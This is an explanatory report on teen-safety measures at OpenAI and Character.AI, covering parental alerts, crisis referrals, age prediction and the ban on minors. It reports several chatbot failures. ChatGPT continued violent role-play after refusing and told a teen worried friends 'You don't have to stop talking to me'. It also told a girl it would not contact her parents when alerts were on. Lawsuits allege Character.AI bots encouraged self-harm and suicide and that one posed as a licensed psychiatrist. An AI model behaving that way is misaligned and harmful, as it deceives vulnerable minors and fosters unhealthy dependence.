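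The Institute compared the new accounts with the older ones and concluded that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying conversations, however serious any single message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a suicide plan without her parents receiving an alert.

The Institute's dates make this explanation less certain. It received the suicide alert on 28 August, three days after the second round of tests began, and the eating-disorder alert on 11 September, the day after OpenAI introduced alerts of that kind. The new accounts also differed from the older ones in how long they had been linked, which could explain at least some of the missing alerts. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what triggers an alert, although precise details might help teenagers avoid triggering one.

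The Institute compared ChatGPT with mental health apps designed for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. OpenAI has a harder job because those apps have far fewer users and a narrower purpose, but the comparison shows that a company can provide human contact within minutes if it designs its service to do so.

### Crisis referrals and the protections that held

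The Institute also tested whether ChatGPT referred teenagers to crisis resources. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the Institute's 390 mental health prompts called for one. Testers sent the same prompts before and after the launch from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
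| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After ChatGPT for Teens launched, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary. It had missed 23 per cent before the launch, so most of the problem predated it. The bigger change was that ChatGPT mentioned hotlines and professionals less often, and parents or other trusted adults more often. Hotlines matter most to teenagers who can't safely talk to a parent, though for many teenagers a parent is the best person to turn to.

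The results varied by subject. On depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88 to 77 per cent, although the share with any of the three resources stayed at 88 per cent. On drugs and alcohol it rose from 4 to 58 per cent. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. Because it both missed needed referrals and gave unneeded ones, adding more referrals alone would not correct its errors.

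Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13 per cent did. The replies also became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on matched prompts.

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot attribute these differences to ChatGPT for Teens, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The Institute also did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with one another, and it tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area.

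*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because a rising total does not show what share of the people who needed a hotline saw one. The referral counts that California will collect have the same limitation. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish that share for teenagers in crisis.

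ChatGPT generally refused to help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and it refused explicit sexual and romantic role-play. It would not give a 13-year-old a minimum number of calories to eat or help her hide her behaviour from her mother, and it recognised dangerous physical symptoms and told her to see a doctor. The Institute's clinicians judged much of this advice sound. Most of the serious failures were in connecting teenagers with someone who could help.

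ChatGPT was less consistent about violent role-play, and sometimes continued a scene just after saying it would not. The limits on companion-like language seemed to have changed little. Testers sent 168 prompts about relationships and growing up from accounts of two ages, and most replies were much the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

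The Institute also objects to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me". That objection is debatable, because these are ordinary courtesies and a reply without them might seem cold to a frightened teenager. ChatGPT's message telling a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, when alerts were on for her linked account, is harder to defend. OpenAI's staff send the alerts, so the statement may be literally true of the chatbot, but a teenager would take it as a promise that her parents would not find out.

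The study features were easy to avoid. When Study mode was off, ChatGPT usually suggested it but then completed the homework in all 80 tests, compared with about 80 per cent of tests before the launch. Teenagers could also leave Study mode during the hours a parent had set. OpenAI told Axios that this was deliberate and that it had chosen a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers. Its help page accurately describes study hours as a way to choose how new chats start. Quiet hours are supposed to block ChatGPT completely, but testers found a simple way around them.

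### Changes since October, and how many families have linked accounts

By late November 2026, OpenAI had told parents about the delay after linking and started to introduce the new alerts about violence. It does not appear to have announced any change to crisis referrals or to how it decides when to alert a parent about self-harm. Its help page still does not list the time of the conversation among the details an alert may contain.

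OpenAI also does not appear to have published how many families have linked accounts. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky listed that number among the things they could not find out, along with how long alerts take and how often they fail, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI does release other figures about its teenage users. On the day the Institute published its assessment, the company announced that nearly 1.2 million teenagers had used its interactive learning visuals in one week, and that fewer than 2 per cent spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT.

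Few accounts are probably linked if parents treat ChatGPT like other services. Golin told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use parental controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. To use ChatGPT's, parents must open an account, persuade their teenager to accept an invitation and keep up with settings that change several times a year. OpenAI told Engadget in August that it currently limits alerts to linked accounts. It did not say what it would do if it flagged messages about an eating disorder from a teenager with no linked parent.

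## ChatGPT's age prediction and the misclassification of users

OpenAI can't rely on parents to identify its teenage users, so it also built software that estimates a user's age. Altman made the case for it in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published on 16 September 2025, two weeks before the company launched parental controls. He explained that OpenAI holds three principles that conflict. It wants conversations with AI to be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. It wants adults to be able to use ChatGPT as they like, "within very broad bounds of safety". For teenagers, however, it puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

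In Altman's examples, an adult who asks for flirtatious conversation should get it, and an adult writing a story that depicts a suicide should get help with it. A teenager should get neither, even for creative writing. Altman wrote that people inside OpenAI describe the rule for adults as "Treat our adult users like adults".

These rules are hard to combine because OpenAI doesn't know every user's age, so some people will get the wrong set. Altman decided that adults should bear most of that burden, and ChatGPT would apply the rules for under-18s when a user's age was in doubt. In some cases or countries, OpenAI might also ask for an identity document, which he called "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy one.

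The argument for treating users as minors when their age is uncertain is that mistaking a minor for an adult does more harm than the reverse. If ChatGPT mistakes a novelist for a teenager, she loses help with a chapter until she proves her age. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult may lose a protection when he needs it. The argument is persuasive as long as few adults are affected and they can easily regain access. It also assumes that adults get the freedom the system was supposed to make possible.

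Altman promised that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and then the authorities if harm was imminent. Age prediction alone is not enough to do this, because it estimates a user's age without identifying the parents.

### From trials to a worldwide rollout

On the day of Altman's post, OpenAI called age prediction a long-term project. The company conceded in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It recommended parental controls as the most reliable protection in the meantime.

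OpenAI began testing age prediction around November 2025. Adults complained from the start that ChatGPT had put them in the version for teenagers, according to TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca*, and the problem remained when OpenAI launched the system more widely about two months later. Launching with the problem unresolved could have been reasonable if few adults were misclassified, but OpenAI gave no trial results in its launch announcement.

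On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began applying age prediction to personal ChatGPT accounts everywhere except the European Union. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI said the EU would follow "in the coming weeks" to account for regional requirements. Reuters linked the launch to OpenAI's preparations for allowing adult content (*OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*, 2026).

The EU rollout, promised within weeks, was delayed for months. In February 2026, OpenAI emailed users in the EU that it would start estimating ages across all its services, according to TechRider's *ChatGPT va verifica vârsta utilizatorilor din UE*. Later that year, OpenAI's blueprint for youth safety in Europe still said that age prediction would come to the EU "soon". When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, OpenAI was still promising on its help page to start in the coming weeks, as SMARTmania's *ChatGPT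 for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé* noted. Czech users may therefore not yet have had automatic placement.

On 1 September, Tageblatt's *EU-Kommission zieht die Schrauben an* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had come under stricter EU supervision and that OpenAI had until the end of November to meet its new duties, which include better protection of minors. By mid-November, OpenAI's help page no longer made an exception for the EU, but it gave no start date. Age prediction therefore probably reached the EU between late August and mid-November 2026, though it could have started earlier if the help page was out of date. OpenAI does not appear to have announced the date.

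The launch of ChatGPT for Teens added restrictions for adults misclassified as minors. In January, these adults faced limits on certain content. Since August, they have also had more frequent reminders to take a break and the teenage version's other limits. For example, a teacher misclassified as a teenager could get a suggestion to switch to Study mode while preparing model answers. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, OpenAI expected to finish introducing the new version within two weeks, so adults who were already misclassified would have received these changes quickly.

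### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Unlike the distress classifier, which evaluates messages, age prediction evaluates an account. It combines the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how their habits change over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may also use the general topics someone talks about.

TechRadar suggests that the adults most likely to be misclassified as under 18 are those who have new accounts, use ChatGPT late at night or ask about subjects that interest young people. For example, a 30-year-old tutor might have opened his account last month, write mostly after midnight and ask about school exams. None of these signals is strong evidence that he is under 18, but they could add up. TechRadar's suggestion is a reasonable inference from the list of signals, though OpenAI has not published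 how much weight each one carries.

OpenAI uses age prediction as an extra check that can override the age a user gave at sign-up. The override is necessary because a 14-year-old can enter any year of birth, but it also means that adults who give their real age can still be misclassified as minors.

When the software estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies much the same content protections that linked teenage accounts have had since September 2025. In January OpenAI also listed depictions of self-harm among the material it would reduce. OpenAI shows no advertisements in these accounts, so it could lose some revenue whenever it classifies a user as under 18, whether correctly or not. It therefore has a commercial reason to set a high threshold for that classification, which conflicts with its stated caution.

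ChatGPT applies the same restrictions when the age prediction is uncertain or the software has too little information. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had cited this default the previous autumn, when critics asked how it would keep children away from erotica. One of them, the lawyer Jenny Kim, accused the company of "using people like guinea pigs".

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

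OpenAI said that using the system would teach it which signals improve accuracy. It will probably learn more about adults mistaken for minors than about minors mistaken for adults, because adults reveal the error when they verify their age, while a 15-year-old who is enjoying the adult version has no reason to report it. Unless OpenAI checks a sample of accounts in some other way, it could steadily reduce complaints without getting better at identifying teenagers.

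Specialists would call ChatGPT's age prediction *age inference*, meaning an estimate of a person's age from their behaviour. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* groups it with YouTube's system and criticises OpenAI's new term for adding to the confusion in an industry trying to standardise its vocabulary. The difference between age inference and age verification matters to users because inference works in the background, while verification requires them to do something.

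### Adults treated as minors, and minors treated as adults

The evidence that ChatGPT treats adults as minors comes mainly from complaints. In January, TechRadar reported that several paying subscribers said they had been downgraded to the version for teenagers, and SMARTmania found adults making the same complaint in August. These reports show that the fault occurred and persisted, but not how common it was, because adults whom the software judged correctly had nothing to complain about.

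The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had misidentified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* dates the figure only to "one point", and NDTV dates it to one stage of testing, so the error rate may have been higher or lower by the time OpenAI launched the system. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

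Both parts of that reply may be true, but neither gives an error rate. Experts told Engadget in August that OpenAI had published no rate for either kind of error, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, which also suggests that age prediction misses some teenagers, but this result gives no rate for real users.

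The reported figure of 12 per cent of minors passing as adults is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule of treating users as minors when in doubt. If the figure is right, the software either wrongly rated those minors as very likely to be adults or used a threshold less cautious than the rule suggests. The first kind of error could easily occur with teenagers who use ChatGPT much as adults do, for work or programming.

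About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, according to Engadget. If the software misclassified 12 per cent of them as adults, 12 million minors would have had the adult version. The true number could be lower, because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up receive the protections whatever the software predicts, and it is not clear whether the 12 per cent figure accounts for them.

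Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of adults the system wrongly classifies as teenagers, so any calculation has to assume a rate. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about 700 million were adults. Misclassifying 1 per cent of them would put 7 million adults under teenage limits.

Under these assumptions the software would flag 95 million people, of whom 88 million would be minors. Its precision would therefore be about 93 per cent, but it would still misclassify 7 million adults. A distress classifier with the same false-positive rate would be far less precise, because about one user in eight is a teenager, while acute distress is much rarer.

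### What happens when OpenAI moves the threshold

A simplified model shows roughly how many more adults OpenAI would flag if it lowered the threshold to miss fewer teenagers. Suppose the software gives each account a score, with higher scores for accounts that look younger, and that the scores of adults and of minors form two bell curves of equal width. Let *d* be the distance between the centres of the curves and *t* the threshold, both measured in standard deviations, with *t* counted from the centre of the adults' curve. Then:

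share of adults wrongly flagged = 1 − Φ(*t*)

share of minors missed = Φ(*t* − *d*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Missing 12 per cent of minors while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of adults implies that *d* is about 3.5 and *t* about 2.3. Keeping *d* the same and moving only the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold *t* | Adults wrongly flagged, of 700 million | Minors missed, of 100 million |
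|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.1% (0.7 million) | 34% (34 million) |
| 2.3 | 1% (7 million) | 12% (12 million) |
| 1.6 | 5% (35 million) | 3% (3 million) |

Only the 12 per cent in the middle row comes from reporting about OpenAI, and the other figures follow from assumptions. Real scores won't form neat bell curves, but the general pattern is likely to hold. Moving from the top row to the middle one protects 22 million more minors and flags 6.3 million more adults. Moving down one more row protects about 9 million more minors and flags 28 million more adults, or roughly three adults for each additional minor.

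Whether that last step is worth taking depends on how well OpenAI's appeal process works for those adults. A company that puts teenagers' safety first might well accept the threshold if every misclassified adult could and would correct the mistake with a one-minute selfie, but the threshold would be much harder to defend if some had no way to correct it.

The 12 per cent figure does not distinguish between missed minors of different ages. Treating a user who is a month short of 18 as an adult is a small mistake, because that user behaves much like someone who has just turned 18 and the error lasts only a few weeks, but treating a 13-year-old as an adult is a large one. Publishing an error rate for each year of age would show whether the software mostly fails near the boundary or also misses young children.

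### Why "adult mode" never arrived

These errors mattered most for the freedom that Altman had promised adults. In October 2025 he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, a feature that became known as adult mode. The announcement surprised many OpenAI staff and executives, according to Futurism's account of the Journal's reporting.

OpenAI missed its original launch date of December 2025. That month Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, said she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters. When OpenAI briefed its council of well-being advisers on the plan in January, they opposed it unanimously. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, they objected that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would find ways to access it. One adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach", thinking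 of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

OpenAI told the council that it intended to proceed anyway. Sherwood News describes the members as "furious". They could not stop a launch, but their unanimous objection was a serious warning, particularly because it concerned the same kind of attachment OpenAI had cited in defending its decision to route people away from GPT-4o.

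In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying that it had more important improvements to make and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). According to NDTV, the Journal's sources also cited competing products, caution inside the company and unresolved technical problems. Age prediction was among the most significant of those problems.

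A system that had misclassified 12 per cent of minors as adults was clearly too weak to keep minors away from erotica on its own. If even one in ten of those 12 million had looked for it, that would be 1.2 million teenagers. It is less clear why OpenAI would have relied on age prediction alone. Altman had promised erotica for *verified* adults, and if all users had to verify their age through Persona first, with their face or a document, the accuracy of age prediction would have mattered much less.

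In the press accounts, age prediction controls access to the feature, which suggests that OpenAI was considering admitting anyone the software judged to be an adult. That would have been more convenient for adults and more private, but it would also have admitted teenagers the software mistook for adults. OpenAI could have asked for proof of age only from people who wanted this one feature, and used predictions for everything else.

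On 26 March, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely after scrutiny from staff and investors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. TechSpot noted that OpenAI was also focusing on other products, which was the reason it had recently given for closing its video app, Sora.

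Better age prediction might not have saved the plan for an adult mode. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* summarises a Financial Times report that critics worried about unhealthy attachments as well as about minors. Adults can become dependent on a chatbot too, so even perfect age prediction would have addressed only the concern about minors.

By early September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT continued to restrict requests for erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have set a date since. The delay weakens the bargain Altman originally offered, in which adults would accept some misclassification and perhaps an identity check, partly so that OpenAI could give them more freedom. By late 2026, adults had been subject to misclassification for most of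 a year without receiving the best-known of the promised freedoms.

### How an adult gets the full service back

In January OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age and restore full access. It said they could do this under Settings > Account, where they could also check whether ChatGPT had added the restrictions. By mid-November the help page opened with the warning that "age verification availability varies by account".

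If a new age prediction moves adults from the ordinary version of ChatGPT to the one for teenagers, OpenAI says they can verify their age at any time. It sends them an email and shows them a prompt in ChatGPT explaining what has happened and what to do. Subscribers whose messages went to another model in September 2025 got no such notice.

Other adults have no such assurance. OpenAI tells people "in other situations" to check whether their settings offer verification. This group could include an adult who was misclassified as a teenager when her account was new, since no later prediction moved her from one version to the other. OpenAI does not explain why some accounts are ineligible, and it gives adults with those accounts only an address for questions about age prediction.

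For a time, a fault in the mobile apps made them display the option to verify even in accounts that could not use it, so an adult might press the button and be unable to verify. OpenAI acknowledged the problem on its help page and said that the reliable way to check whether the option was available was to open the verification page in a web browser.

The predictions can also change. ChatGPT may treat someone as an adult for months and then classify them as probably under 18. Once a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. But the option to verify doesn't appear in the settings of accounts already classified as adult, so most adults apparently can't verify their age until ChatGPT misclassifies them.

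Persona's check can also fail. OpenAI says it receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona, which implies that a selfie may produce only another estimate. An adult whom ChatGPT has misclassified could therefore fail the selfie check too if they look young, and would then need a document. Someone who runs out of attempts has to contact customer support, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* The restrictions may stay until the check succeeds.

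An adult misclassified as a minor can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions in place, and nobody has to verify their age just because of a prediction. The rules are stricter in Italy, where the law requires an age check. In early 2026, users there had 60 days to complete it before losing certain features, according to PC Gamer. By December, OpenAI was giving instructions for recovering accounts it had deactivated because their owners missed the deadline.

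The recovery check runs through Stripe, a payments company, and restores access without changing whether ChatGPT treats the user as a teenager. An Italian adult who missed the deadline and is also stuck in the teenage version has to prove his age twice, first to Stripe and then to Persona. OpenAI may have good technical reasons for keeping the two checks separate, but the process is not fast or simple.

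On balance, OpenAI kept its January promise to the adults it moves from one version to the other, but weakened it for some of the rest. How serious this is depends on how many accounts are ineligible, and OpenAI does not appear to have published that number. It also hasn't published how many people appeal, how many succeed or how long they wait. A high success rate would mean that the appeal process works, but also that the software had misjudged many adults.

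### Who corrects the mistake when the user is a teenager

Adults misclassified as minors lose part of the service and so have a reason to appeal, but minors misclassified as adults have no similar reason to object. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes automatic transfers to the adult version for users the company identifies as 18 or older, which it was introducing gradually in the autumn of 2026. A transfer can follow from a verified date of birth or from ChatGPT's estimate that the user is now an adult.

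The user and any linked parent get about a week's notice. Then the protections end and the accounts are unlinked, so the parent loses both the controls and the alerts. This is right for a user who really is 18, since a parent should not supervise an adult's account without the adult's consent.

If the user is really 16, only she can stop the transfer, by verifying her age with Persona. OpenAI does not let parents do this for her and advises them to talk to her about it. A teenager who wants the adult version can just wait. A teenager who has been hiding suicidal thoughts could lose the alerts when the transfer happens, even though her parent knew her age all along and had a week to report the error.

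OpenAI has reason to be careful, because a controlling parent might falsely claim that an adult daughter is still 16. But it could postpone the transfer when a linked parent objects and ask the account holder for proof of age. A parent's objection is better evidence of a teenager's age than the times of day she uses ChatGPT.

### Privacy

Altman had argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like that given to a patient's conversations with a doctor. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, which may include the topics they discuss. The analysis is automated and looks at general patterns, so it is less intrusive than an employee reading the chats, but OpenAI still draws personal conclusions from conversations that people started for other reasons. Biometric Update objects that such a system gathers ever more data, which helps protect young people but is also useful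 for improving the model.

The selfie and identity checks worry users more. TechRadar reported that some suspected OpenAI was preparing to demand everyone's identity under the pretext of protecting children, while others feared it would train its models on what they submitted. OpenAI denied this. According to its help page, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of the check, and OpenAI never receives either. Users may cover the number on their identity card before uploading it.

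OpenAI keeps the date of birth or estimated age it gets from the check. It says that it stores this information securely and uses it only as its privacy policy describes. The seven-day limit applies to the images that Persona holds, and the help page gives no comparable limit for the age information that OpenAI keeps. Age information is far less sensitive than a passport photograph, but users who read only "deleted within 7 days" could easily think the limit covers everything.

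Biometric Update also criticised OpenAI for calling Persona a "fast, simple" and secure identity service without plainly using words such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition". OpenAI's later help page is clearer. It uses the term "age verification" throughout and explains that Persona takes a real-time photo of the user's face and compares it with the user's document if it has one.

In February 2025, European data protection authorities called for age checks to be "the least intrusive possible", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. Age prediction has a good claim to meet that standard if the alternative is to check everyone. At the assumed false-positive rate of 1 per cent, 7 million adults would have a reason to show Persona their face or a document, compared with 700 million if OpenAI verified every adult.

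That comparison leaves out the analysis of behaviour, which affects nearly all users who have not verified their age, including adults the software judges correctly. Anyone who minds this analysis more than a single identity check might prefer to verify, but adults whose settings lack the option can only object by email. OpenAI could give them the choice by offering verification to every adult, which would also protect them from being misjudged later.

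## Restrictions on minors at Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI and Meta used age prediction to stop teenagers from talking to chatbot characters at all, whereas ChatGPT restricts some content but still answers users whom OpenAI's software classifies as probably under 18. Character.AI, whose users chat with imitations of celebrities, fictional figures and characters they invent, announced its ban on 29 October 2025. Almost three months later, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its own characters.

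### Character.AI's four-week cut-off

*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that users under 18 would lose access by 25 November to "open-ended" chat, in which a user can write anything to a character. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and reduce that limit over the following weeks. Teenagers had just under four weeks' notice, whereas ChatGPT subscribers had been given no start date for the safety routing that began a month earlier.

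Minors could keep their accounts and use characters in other ways, such as to make videos, stories and streams. They could also create images and reread old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

On the day it closed the chats, the company launched a replacement called Stories. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* describes how a player picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and then steers the plot by choosing between branches. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, told the BBC that such features would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot (*Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*). That is plausible, because a player choosing between branches has little room to confide in a character or build a private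 relationship with it. But Character.AI does not appear to have published any test of Stories, and it still has to check the premises that players write themselves.

Character.AI introduced its own model to identify minors, which estimates a user's age partly from the characters they choose to talk to, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company combined its own tools with those of Persona, the identity-checking firm that OpenAI also uses.

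A user's choice of characters is weak evidence of age. A 25-year-old woman who enjoys school dramas might look like a teenager, and a 15-year-old boy who talks mostly to a military historian might look like an adult. The company had better information about users who entered a teenage birthday, but it relied on users being honest.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about 10 per cent of Character.AI's 20 million users stood to lose their chats. The Verge reported that under 10 per cent of users declared themselves minors. That count excludes teenagers who lied about their age, so the true number of minors was probably higher.

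Several critics who welcomed the ban doubted that the company could enforce it. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy while doing so. ParentsTogether, a parents' organisation that had helped test the app, also found the enforcement plans unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar questions the day after the announcement.

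### The company's reasons and the Garcia suit

Character.AI said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter in its chats and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted by SiliconANGLE). The second concern explains why the company removed the chats instead of trying to filter them better. A filter can block a sexual message, but it can't stop a teenager from growing attached to a character whose every message is harmless. Anand added that the long-term effects of talking to chatbots might be unhealthy and were not fully understood.

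In October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, the company announced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek. A year later, it decided that such filtering was not enough.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. According to her lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. The suit alleged that the attachment led him to withdraw from his family, and that in his last conversation the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). Garcia also alleged that Character.AI did not alert her or offer him help when he wrote about suicide (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging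 chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

The allegations describe two failures. The first is the missing response to suicidal messages, which Character.AI could have addressed with a distress classifier, a referral to a crisis line and an alert to a parent, much as OpenAI has tried to do. The second is the attachment, which formed over many conversations and might not have been apparent from any single message. If Garcia's account is right, better replies to suicidal messages might have helped her son but would not have ended the relationship she blamed.

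Other families had sued. Two in Texas accused Character.AI of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17, and alleged that a chatbot had suggested that killing parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time.

After the Florida judge let most of her claims proceed, Garcia settled in January 2026 with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available at the time, Duffy reports, and no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay said the families had received "some small measure of justice" but that the settlement must not be seen as an ending.

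Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after a girl who died by suicide at 14, told the BBC that Character.AI had acted only under sustained pressure and before regulators could force it to. The timing supports him, and the company itself cited regulators, but no US law required the ban. Shortly before Character.AI adopted it, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots and minors because he thought it might amount to a ban. He wrote, as quoted by Government Technology, that "we cannot prepare our youth for a future where AI is ubiquitous" by keeping them away from it.

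### The sudden loss of a companion

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but worried about its first weeks. She told KQED, in *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, that some teenagers might feel as if their best friend or boyfriend had just died, and that parents often did not know how attached their children were. She asked California's public health department to warn parents. The department did not tell KQED whether it would.

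Halpern pointed out that some suicidal behaviour had been associated with the abrupt loss of a chatbot. KQED describes the case of a 14-year-old in Florida who became despondent after his mother took away his phone to punish him. After his death, she came to see his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One case, interpreted afterwards by a parent, cannot show how much the loss of the chatbot contributed, but it is a good reason for a company to be careful when it cuts off about two million young people in the same month.

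Character.AI said it had tried to soften the change. It consulted specialists in teenage online safety, gave users lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers, and announced the deadline in the app, on its blog and on Reddit and Discord. The shrinking daily limit was meant to get teenagers used to chatting less before the chats ended.

The two-hour limit may have had little effect at first. US states said in a 2026 court filing that active users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). If teenagers in 2025 had similar habits, the limit would not have reduced a typical user's time until later in the four weeks. The heaviest users, who were probably the most attached, would have noticed it immediately.

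Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media preferred a tapering limit to an overnight stop but wanted a more gradual one. He also argued that Character.AI should connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence on a chatbot. He accused the company of "pulling the plug without taking responsibility for the harm". Jain also worried about sudden loss, and objected that the ban left in place the design features that make people, including adults, dependent.

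The teenagers' own views are poorly recorded. RoboRhythms' *How Character AI's 18+ New Policy Works* describes Reddit users who thought the ban was unfair and punished everyone for the actions of a few. Their comments are weak evidence of what two million people thought. Some teenagers may have been relieved, and many may have used another app. Anand told The Verge that teenagers who met restrictions had moved to less safe services, which is a serious objection to any company acting alone. More than 70 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions, according to a Common Sense Media study cited by Fortune (2025), so other services had many potential users.

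Character.AI does not appear to have published anything about how its teenage users fared after 25 November. It could have surveyed those who stayed for Stories, or counted how many used the mental health resources it listed. Without such evidence, nobody can tell whether Halpern's fears came true or whether the taper helped.

### Character.AI after the ban

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and released an unredacted version of its complaint on 7 October. The state alleges that chatbots encouraged users, at least some of them children, to starve or cut themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. The complaint's examples date from 2025, and it is unclear how the chats came about. They are evidence about the service that the company closed to minors, but provide little evidence of how well the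 closure worked.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour that October and could not. This is mildly encouraging, but one journalist's informal test could easily miss a rare fault. The test also covered only what the characters write and did not examine the company's age checks. No independent test of those checks seems to have appeared, so the critics' main doubt from October 2025 remains unanswered.

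Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that a chatbot had claimed to be a psychiatrist and given a false licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. An age limit does not protect adults who believe such a claim.

The company confirmed in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of the cost of computing power and specialist staff, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The company blamed legal and regulatory trouble as well as operational problems.

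It is unclear how much the ban reduced use. Mint reports about 12 million active users at the time of the bankruptcy, compared with the 20 million reported a year earlier. But the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) still put the number at more than 20 million a month. If the lower figure is right and the counts are comparable, the company lost about 8 million users, four times as many as the ban was expected to affect. In that case, other changes must also have mattered, such as the company's removal of popular Disney characters after a legal threat.

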